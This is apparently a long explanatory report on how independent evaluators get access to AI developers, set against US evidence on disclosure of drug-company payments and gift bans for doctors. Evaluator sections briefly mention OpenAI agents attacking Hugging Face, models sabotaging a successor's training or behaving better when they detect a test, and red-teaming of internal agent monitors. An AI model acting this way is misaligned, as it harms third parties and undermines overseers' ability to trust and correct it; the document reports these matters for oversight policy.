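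METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether a finding depended heavily on missing evidence. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the report was about what makes AI research faster and a detailed account might have helped rivals speed up. But the same reason could justify removing almost any good evidence on the subject, and outsiders can't check whether a redaction also spared Anthropic some embarrassment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regretted that it had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have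 shown whether the acceleration would continue. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full report.

Many people will have heard of the finding only through the news. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group", but did not mention the uncertainty or the redactions. A right to describe what is missing from the report mainly helps people who read it.

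### What METR learned from the private version

The investigation also allowed METR to make a criticism that required access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version had acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's research a good deal, but had put the factor at less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

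Both phrases are true of 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. A factor of two also matters in Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation could plausibly be the cause.

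In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the company might have crossed its early warning threshold by then. In a personal article, Ajeya Cotra concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

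It isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Crossing a safety threshold is awkward for a company that had said publicly that it was below it. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that same week it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Some of them might have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR's conclusion is therefore a poor test of its independence. A better test is its criticism of the August wording, which relied on private figures that Anthropic could have redacted but evidently let METR publish.

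### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The promise followed new details of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send embedded evaluators:

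| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
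| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, and no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of all four but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, its work may make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about how safe they are.

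Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can see some of OpenAI's private tests and many records from earlier training and testing. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

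Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. That seems a useful rule, because it gives OpenAI a small reason to grant each request.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so if Transluce found something alarming in one of those models, it could tell the committee but not the public.

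The same committee hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not settled. It is part of the foundation's board, although Transluce calls it independent. Kalkar and colleagues wanted an outside arbitrator who could make binding decisions.

Apollo, quoted by Mowshowitz, explains that under its agreement it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over evidence from its critics. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

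### Is this the access Altman promised?

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only with people on an approved list, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

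Von Arx argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee can mention a document that an evaluator could not have requested because she did not know or suspect that it existed.

Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also presented the programme as a way of keeping promises it had made in a White House accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible but noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

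The disagreement had grown by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo thought OpenAI's limits left too little room for an embedded assessment that people could trust. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

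Apollo was thus willing to criticise a company while it still depended on that company's permission, and its contract made this easier. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had described the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public as essential to the agreement. Without that right, an evaluator might have had to choose between breaking its contract and publishing a report that looked more thorough than it was.

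### Three researchers lose their jobs

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the programme, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

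Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that lets evaluators in needs its staff to protect secrets, and an employee who shares the wrong file, even with a trustworthy evaluator, may have broken a reasonable rule. But whoever was right, other employees are likely to tell evaluators less if they believe that colleagues lost their jobs partly because of their dealings with METR.

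OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help a little here, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk to evaluators. But everyone else learns that the company will find out about an unplanned conversation with an evaluator.

### Revocable access and social ties

A more general objection to embedded evaluators is that the developer chooses them, decides how long they stay and need not invite them back. Adan and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on people who depend on industry's infrastructure, and Transluce's pilot is a good example. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to write a frank report about OpenAI while negotiating with it over the next assessment.

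Social ties could also influence evaluators. People who work for months in a company's offices get to know its staff, rely on their help and come to like some of them. They may find it harder to call a friend's work careless than a stranger's. Some may also hope for a job at the company, or have had one. Former employees aren't always friendly to the company, though. Tom Cunningham, who is now on METR's technical staff, left OpenAI's economics team after complaining that it was becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures, which can't capture ordinary friendships, and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict moves between jobs.

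No published study seems to have measured how such ties affect AI evaluators. The medical evidence gives some cause for concern, since cheap lunches changed what doctors prescribed, and close colleagues influenced one another more than distant ones. But hardly anyone reviews a doctor's many routine choices, while critics closely read the few long reports METR publishes. This scrutiny should make obvious favouritism harder, though it would not reveal which questions METR left out.

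Researchers could test for this kind of bias by having a second team, which had never met the developer's staff, read the same documents and interview transcripts and write its conclusions before seeing the first team's. If the embedded team consistently judged the developer more favorably, social ties would be a likely explanation. The embedded team might also have understood the company better, so the two teams would need to compare the reasons for their conclusions.

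### What outsiders miss

Embedded evaluators reply that those who stay outside learn too little. Outside tests usually cover the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can. A model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor.
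- Safety depends on a company's procedures as well as on its models. An outsider who tests a model can't see whether the company monitors every use of it or how staff respond to a warning.
- Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, and may then behave better than usual.

Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. But METR's work supports the argument, because it uncovered weaknesses that nobody could have found by typing questions into a chatbot. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research had done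 the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

An evaluator can also miss something important when a developer gives it access too late or too briefly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not need OpenAI's money, could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, so the public had to take OpenAI's word. Public funding would not have helped, because the institute lacked access rather than money.

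Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they let in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a leak from METR could do more damage than a leak from any single developer.

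Keeping evaluators out would remove the social ties but also most of the evidence, so better contract terms are a more promising remedy. Some contracts already include useful terms, such as Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work and Transluce's promise to publish refused requests. Others would be easy to add, such as fixing the length of access in advance so that a developer could not end a visit early after an unwelcome finding.

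Using several evaluators may help too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to embed people from more than one organisation. If three teams study the same company and one leaves suddenly, the other two can ask why. But a developer could give the friendliest team the best access, so the teams would need similar terms.

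While access remains voluntary, a developer can refuse all outside evaluators. That will become harder from 2028, when an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission outside audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

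## The US law that made payments to doctors public

AI developers do not have to disclose which creators, testers and researchers they pay. The US government has published drug companies' payments to doctors since 2014, under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Senators Charles Grassley and Herb Kohl sponsored the law, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Interest in disclosure had grown because doctors' ties to industry were so common. *Sunshine Act Effects on Physicians* (Agrawal, Brennan and Budetti, 2014) cites a 2007 study in which 94% of American doctors had a relationship with industry and 83% received gifts.

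### What companies have to report

The law requires companies, not doctors, to report payments. Its text, published by the Social Security Administration as *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests*, applies to makers of drugs, devices and supplies covered by Medicare and similar public programmes. They must report the date, value and type of each payment, the doctor's name and any drug the payment promoted. Doctors then have 45 days to check the entries before the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, adds them to the Open Payments database.

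The law only requires that payments be disclosed. CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) notes that the programme prohibits no payments, and the agency declines to say which ones might be conflicts of interest.

Companies don't have to report very small gifts. The limit was originally $10, unless a doctor's gifts from the company totaled more than $100 in a year. Both figures rise with consumer prices, and CMS's *Data Collection* lists them as $13.82 and $138.13 for 2026. A company would not have to report a $13 lunch, the typical meal in the blood-thinner study, if it gave the doctor nothing else that year.

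The law also exempts free samples for patients, discounts, and loans of a device for up to 90 days so that a doctor can try it. A register of AI companies' gifts that copied the loan exemption would leave out most previews of unreleased models. Drug and device companies can delay publication of some research payments for up to four years, or until regulators approve the product if that comes sooner.

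Congress extended the law in 2018. Since 2021 companies have also had to record payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and people in several other professions, according to CMS's *Law and Policy*.

The penalties are modest. CMS can fine a company $1,000 to $10,000 for each payment it fails to report, up to $150,000 a year. For knowing violations, the fine is $10,000 to $100,000 per payment, up to $1 million a year. The government adjusts these basic amounts annually, according to eCFR's *Penalties for failure to report*. Even at the lowest fine, a company reaches the first limit after 150 missing payments, and omitting thousands more that year doesn't increase the total.

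In the year to September 2025, CMS issued no fines, sent nine warning letters and completed four audits, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026). Three of the audits found little or nothing wrong, but the four covered only a small fraction of the approximately 1,800 companies that report payments.

### Did payments fall?

Companies reported $14.67 billion in payments for 2025, a record according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*. The money went to 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other practitioners and 1,327 teaching hospitals, according to CMS's *Data Overview*. General payments are those unrelated to research, such as meals, travel and speaking fees.

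| Year | General payments ($ billion) | Research ($ billion) | Ownership stakes ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.12 | 6.30 | 1.65 | 11.07 |
| 2019 | 3.72 | 6.64 | 1.62 | 11.98 |
| 2020 | 2.19 | 7.05 | 1.39 | 10.63 |
| 2021 | 3.27 | 7.82 | 1.56 | 12.64 |
| 2022 | 3.84 | 8.11 | 1.16 | 13.11 |
| 2023 | 3.32 | 8.43 | 1.39 | 13.14 |
| 2024 | 3.33 | 8.52 | 1.34 | 13.18 |
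| 2025 | 3.92 | 9.50 | 1.25 | 14.67 |

Inflation accounts for much of the growth. The reporting limit, which follows consumer prices, rose from $10.49 in 2018 to $13.46 in 2025. At 2025 prices, the general payments of 2018 would be worth about

*$3.12 billion × 13.46 ÷ 10.49 ≈ $4.0 billion*

General payments have therefore hardly changed in real terms, even though the later figure includes nurse practitioners and others whom the earlier one left out. Research payments have grown by about 18% after inflation. But we can't infer from these totals what companies would have paid without the law.

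The law took effect everywhere at once, so researchers need a comparison group that it affected less. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had disclosure laws. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota each with four neighbouring states, using payments by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019. After the national law, the number of doctors accepting meals each year in the average neighbour of Massachusetts fell by about 888 relative to Massachusetts. The figure for Minnesota's neighbours was almost the same. Payments for travel did not change significantly.

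These estimates are in numbers of doctors, not percentages, which is a problem when the states differ in size. When Cheng and colleagues compared Massachusetts with New York alone, the estimated fall was 6,555 doctors. New York has far more doctors, so the same percentage decline in both states would produce a gap even if the law had done nothing. The study might also understate the effect, because its figures for 2012 and 2013 come from companies that had already disclosed their payments under legal settlements, so the doctors they paid were not entirely hidden before.

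Average payments can also stay the same while their distribution among doctors changes. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, studied how payments changed when disclosure spread to all 50 states. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, an earlier version of their paper found little change in average payments but higher payments to fewer doctors. The same source describes a 2019 study of states that posted payments publicly, in which payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more.

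Manchanda thinks that companies moved money from less loyal doctors to more loyal ones (Medical Xpress, 2019). The public data may have helped them, because each company could now see which doctors its rivals were paying and how much (Medical Xpress, 2019). An AI developer could use a public register of creators' fees in the same way.

Payments to orthopaedic surgeons do not fit this pattern. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used the fact that makers of hip and knee implants had been disclosing payments since a 2007 legal settlement. It linked the national law to a rise in the number of general payments, mostly for food and drink, and a fall in their median value. It found no such change in research payments. Better recording of small meals could account for some of the increase in general payments.

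Disclosure seems to have reduced the number of doctors who accept meals from some large companies. But companies still pay doctors, and those who already had close ties to a company may receive more than before.

### Did doctors prescribe differently?

The best evidence on prescribing comes from Massachusetts, whose own disclosure law took effect in 2009. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used a large insurer's records to compare doctors there with doctors elsewhere, before and after the law. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell.

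Prescriptions for generic drugs fell as well as those for branded ones. If payments work mainly by moving patients from generics to brands, disclosure should have raised the use of generics. One explanation for the fall is that promotion leads doctors to treat more patients overall, as the blood-thinner study found. Another is that something else was reducing prescriptions in Massachusetts at the time.

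The economists Chao and Larkin studied the same law using four years of monthly prescribing data for 5,312 physicians in eight drug classes. They also found that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed less of the marketed drugs than similar doctors in states without disclosure. But the doctors who took the largest payments after the law showed no change in prescribing. The overall effect may therefore have come from doctors who cut back on taking payments, or stopped taking them, to avoid looking unethical.

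Chao and Larkin also found that the law affected new drugs less than older ones, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If sales visits informed doctors, a law that discouraged visits should have affected new drugs most, because doctors know least about those.

Massachusetts restricted some gifts and meals when it introduced disclosure, so neither study shows that publicity caused the whole decline. Disclosure laws in other states seem to have had less effect. In 2012 Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues reported that the laws in Maine and West Virginia changed prescribing little. Cheng and colleagues note that research on prescribing under the national law has used only data from after the law began, which makes it hard to say what the law changed.

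### Did patients use the data?

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, linked a survey of more than 3,500 adults to the Open Payments database. About 65% had seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 5% knew that they had, according to Fierce Healthcare's *65% of patients see doctors who get paid by drug companies*. Her team also surveyed about 2,200 adults just before the first data came out in 2014 and again two years later. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the database had done little to raise awareness.

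Even so, people may have come to trust their doctors a little less. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,388 adults who kept the same doctor over those two years. On a trust scale from 5 to 25, people gave their own doctors an average of 20.5. In states where disclosure was new, the score fell by 0.56 points relative to Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont. Trust in the medical profession, which started lower at 15.4, fell by 0.35 points.

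The decline is small and may be less certain than it looks. Only 144 respondents lived in the three comparison states, and anything else that affected trust there would distort the result. But the finding is plausible, because news reports tended to focus on the doctors who received the most.

In the survey, trust fell whether or not people knew that their own doctor had taken money. Lower trust could be a good thing if it made patients question doctors who take large fees, but a doctor who refused every payment could lose her patients' trust too. Kanter told BioPharma Dive that the problem was noisy information rather than transparency itself. A patient who looks up her doctor will find how much the doctor received and how that compares with other doctors, but not whether the payments affected her treatment.

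### Advisers, estimators and jars of coins

Disclosure might also make the advice itself worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who had to guess the value of six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and could earn up to $5 for a guess close to the true value. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing.

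The experimenters divided the pairs into three groups. In one, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, so both wanted the same thing. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Only one of these groups disclosed the conflict, in a bold note directly under the suggestion. Advisers also wrote down what they privately believed each jar was worth, and earned a bonus for accuracy. These were the averages:

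| | Same interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated, and those who had to disclose it exaggerated about twice as much. Estimators did respond to the warning. Without it, their guesses were on average $3.35 below the advice, and with it they were $6.02 below. But the advice had risen by more than that:

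*$4.00 more exaggeration − $2.67 more discounting = $1.33 higher guesses*

The estimators who received the warning made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the differences in pay were not quite significant.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. A later experiment supported the second explanation. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

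Students tended to undervalue the coin jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the average true value of $18.16, but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure because they were more scattered. Because of this flaw, the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh from detailed information. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout, so a bad reputation could hurt the adviser. Estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

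Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice to roll for prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers gained only if the person they advised chose the worse one. Among people who received the bad recommendation, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but turning it down felt like accusing the adviser of corruption.

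### When disclosure improves advice

Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* notes that the researchers behind the coin-jar experiment did not think disclosure always makes things worse. Sunita Sah, who worked on the dice experiments, has since studied when disclosure helps.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that people were less likely to give in to pressure to follow bad advice if they learned of the adviser's conflict of interest from someone else, made their choice in private or had time to think it over. A patient whose doctor mentions a fee during an appointment has none of these advantages, but someone who looks up the doctor in Open Payments at home has all three, as does someone who reads about a reviewer's free trip in a newspaper.

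A second opinion can also help, but only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was clearly inaccurate. When a new AI model launches, an invited tester's disclosure is therefore less useful if nobody else has been able to try the model.

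The advisers in the coin-jar experiment also could not avoid their conflict of interest, because the experimenters assigned it to them. In later experiments with real money, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers were more likely to turn it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. Sah also found that disclosure can make advice less biased where professional norms strongly favour putting the client first, apparently because it reminds advisers of their duty.

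These findings fit what happened in Massachusetts, where the law seems to have worked mainly on doctors who were willing to give up payments. A doctor can easily refuse a lunch, and a creator can refuse a fee, but an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The coin-jar experiment may therefore be the better guide to the effects of dependence on access. However, the students in that experiment gave their advice anonymously, whereas critics scrutinise evaluators' reports.

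### Research and enforcement

Open Payments has been far more useful to researchers than to patients. NEJM Clinician calls the data a "bonanza for researchers". In the review by Mitchell and colleagues, all but one of the 36 studies date from after 2015, and most used Open Payments data. The blood-thinner study also depended on it.

The records also help investigators, although their effect on enforcement is harder to measure. The Inspector General relied on companies' own spending reports in a fraud alert on speaker programmes, and prosecutors can look up which doctors a company paid in connection with a particular drug.

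Cheng and colleagues cite an official estimate that the law costs companies $180 million a year, about 1.2% of what they reported paying in 2025.

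## Hospitals and medical schools that limited sales visits and gifts

From the mid-2000s, many American academic medical centres, which combine a medical school with teaching hospitals, went beyond disclosure and restricted gifts and meals.

In 2006 a group led by the physician Troyen Brennan proposed in *JAMA* that academic medical centres ban all gifts to doctors, including meals, free samples and payment for travel or for time spent at meetings. The group also wanted strict rules on industry support for research and continuing education, according to MDedge. *Managing conflicts of interest in clinical care* (Chimonas, Evarts and colleagues, 2013) compares this proposal with later ones from the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Institute of Medicine. All three would ban gifts and meals but admit sales representatives who registered, had training and accepted limits on where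 they could go.

Columbia University's *Best Practices for Academic Medical Centers (AMCs)* describes the usual rules. Sales representatives must register, wear badges that distinguish them from hospital staff, see doctors only by appointment and bring no gifts or food. Some centres also penalise representatives and doctors who break the rules. Lexchin (2026) notes in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* that Stanford's gift ban covers even pens and mugs.

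Medical students pushed for these policies too. The American Medical Student Association published its first grades for schools' policies in 2007. The share of schools that banned all gifts and industry-funded meals on site rose from 13% in 2008 to 53% in 2011–12, according to American Medical News (2013).

### Nineteen medical centres, before and after

Ian Larkin and George Loewenstein led the largest study of these policies, published in *JAMA* in 2017. According to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions*, the team followed 2,126 doctors at 19 centres in five states. All the centres restricted detailing at some point between January 2006 and June 2012. The team compared these doctors with 24,593 others in the same states who had similar backgrounds and prescribing habits. The data covered 16.1 million prescriptions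 in eight drug classes.

The centres changed their rules at different times, so the researchers compared equal periods, of up to three years, before and after each centre's own change. The logic of the comparison is

*effect of the policy = change at the centre − change among similar doctors elsewhere*

The second term matters because promoted drugs were also losing a little ground among the comparison doctors.

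Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The policies went with a fall of 1.67 percentage points. Relative to where the drug started, that is

*1.67 ÷ 19.3 ≈ 8.7%*

Both figures describe the same change. Out of every 1,000 prescriptions in the class, the drug went from 193 to about 176. Its maker lost almost 9% of its prescriptions at the centre, but only 17 prescriptions in 1,000 changed. Drugs that companies did not promote gained an average of 0.84 points, or 5.6% of their earlier share. (These are averages per drug, so the gain need not equal the loss.)

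The changes were statistically significant in six of the eight classes. ACP reports that they were not significant for antipsychotics or diabetes drugs.

The policies were not assigned at random, so other differences between centres could affect the results. For example, a centre that bans free lunches may also be teaching its doctors to prescribe generics, and the effect of the teaching would then be counted as an effect of the ban. But a single national event could not easily explain changes that followed 19 policies with different starting dates. *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) reports Larkin as saying that the study could not definitively prove cause and effect but was as good as the evidence could get without a randomised trial.

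CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for employers and insurers, supplied the study's data and employed two of the co-authors. One of them, Brennan, had proposed the policy that the study tested.

### Which rules had an effect

Eleven of the 19 centres regulated gifts, restricted representatives' access and had explicit means of enforcement. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the other eight. If the type of policy made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

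This comparison is still rough because the average centre had only about 110 doctors in the study, and a real effect at a small centre could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The strict centres also adopted their rules as a package, so the study can't show whether the gift ban, the limits on access or the penalties had the largest effect.

Larkin suspects that the gifts influenced prescribing. He told Rea that no centre had barred sales visits completely and that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Prescribing changed even though representatives kept visiting, which suggests that the food had helped make their visits effective. The limits on access may also have contributed by making visits rarer or shorter. If Larkin is right, a university could let AI companies demonstrate their products to its staff and still remove much of the influence by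 refusing free subscriptions and trips.

### Doctors trained under gift restrictions

A medical school's rules might also affect how its students prescribe years after they leave. King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, identified 14 American schools that had restricted gifts by 2004 and compared their 2003 and 2004 graduates with doctors who had graduated before the restrictions began. To allow for general differences between older and younger doctors, they made the same comparison at 20 schools that adopted restrictions only in 2008.

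The researchers looked at prescriptions from July 2008 to March 2009 for three new psychiatric drugs, none of them a breakthrough. For Vyvanse, a stimulant for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the share of stimulant prescriptions was 5.9% among doctors trained under a policy and 7.4% among earlier graduates of the same schools. At the comparison schools it was 9.1% among later graduates and 8.3% among earlier ones. The difference between the two changes is

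*(5.9 − 7.4) − (9.1 − 8.3) = −2.3 percentage points*

After adjusting for specialty, patients' insurance and other differences, King and colleagues reported these odds ratios for choosing the new drug after training under a policy:

| New drug | All 14 schools (95% confidence interval) | Schools with a policy by 2002 | Schools with clear limits on gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse (stimulant) | 0.44 (0.22–0.88) | 0.21 | 0.40 |
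| Invega (antipsychotic) | 0.25 (0.07–0.85) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Pristiq (antidepressant) | 1.54 (0.79–3.03) | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The apparent effects on Vyvanse and Invega are large but imprecise. The raw shares for Vyvanse imply an odds ratio of about 0.71, so much of its estimated effect comes from the adjustments. Only 102 doctors in the study prescribed Invega.

None of the results for Pristiq was significant. King and colleagues attribute them largely to the older doctors from the comparison schools, who prescribed an unusual amount of it. Pristiq had been on sale for only five months when the study period began and made up 0.5% of antidepressant prescriptions. The confidence interval includes both a moderate fall and a threefold rise in the odds, so we can learn little about this drug from the study.

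Many of the 14 schools restricted gifts because of state laws or military rules, which makes it less likely that their students were already unusually sceptical of industry. But the schools may have taught students about drug marketing at the same time, and King and colleagues could not separate the effects of that teaching from those of the gift restrictions.

Lexchin describes two other studies of training. In one, psychiatrists who trained after their programmes adopted conflict-of-interest policies prescribed heavily promoted antidepressants less often than those who trained before, and the gap was wider where the policies were stricter. In the other, doctors in Canada who trained under limits on company contact later found representatives' information less useful than other doctors did, but were just as likely to meet representatives in their offices.

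### Strict and lenient state laws

*Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) compared state laws instead of school policies, using 189 million psychiatric prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. Minnesota and Vermont banned most gifts and published the payments that remained legal. California and Nevada required companies to follow the industry's own code, which limited gifts but allowed meals with educational talks. Maine, West Virginia and Washington, D.C., only required companies to report their total marketing spending to the government.

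For four drugs in their first year on the market, the researchers estimated the odds that a doctor prescribed the drug at all in a given month, relative to doctors in places without such laws:

| New drug | Gift ban and public disclosure | Gift limits | Non-public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cymbalta (antidepressant) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Invega | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
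| Pristiq | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

King and Bearman describe the figures in the first column as falls in market share of 39% to 83%, but they are reductions in the odds of prescribing. For most of the period, Minnesota's "ban" still allowed a company to give a doctor gifts worth just under $50 a year.

The pattern fits the idea that stricter rules work better. However, the group with bans contains only two states, and the study compares different places rather than the same place before and after a law. If doctors in Minnesota were slow to adopt new drugs for some other reason, that would look like an effect of the ban.

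King and Bearman tried to check whether a state's political climate explained the results by looking at Colorado, where the legislature passed a disclosure law in 2006 but the governor vetoed it. If political climate were the explanation, Colorado's doctors should also have prescribed less. Prescriptions there did not fall significantly for any of the four drugs, although three of the estimates were somewhat below 1. They also found that prescriptions for Invega fell by half in Vermont after the state extended its ban to all gifts, including food, in 2009.

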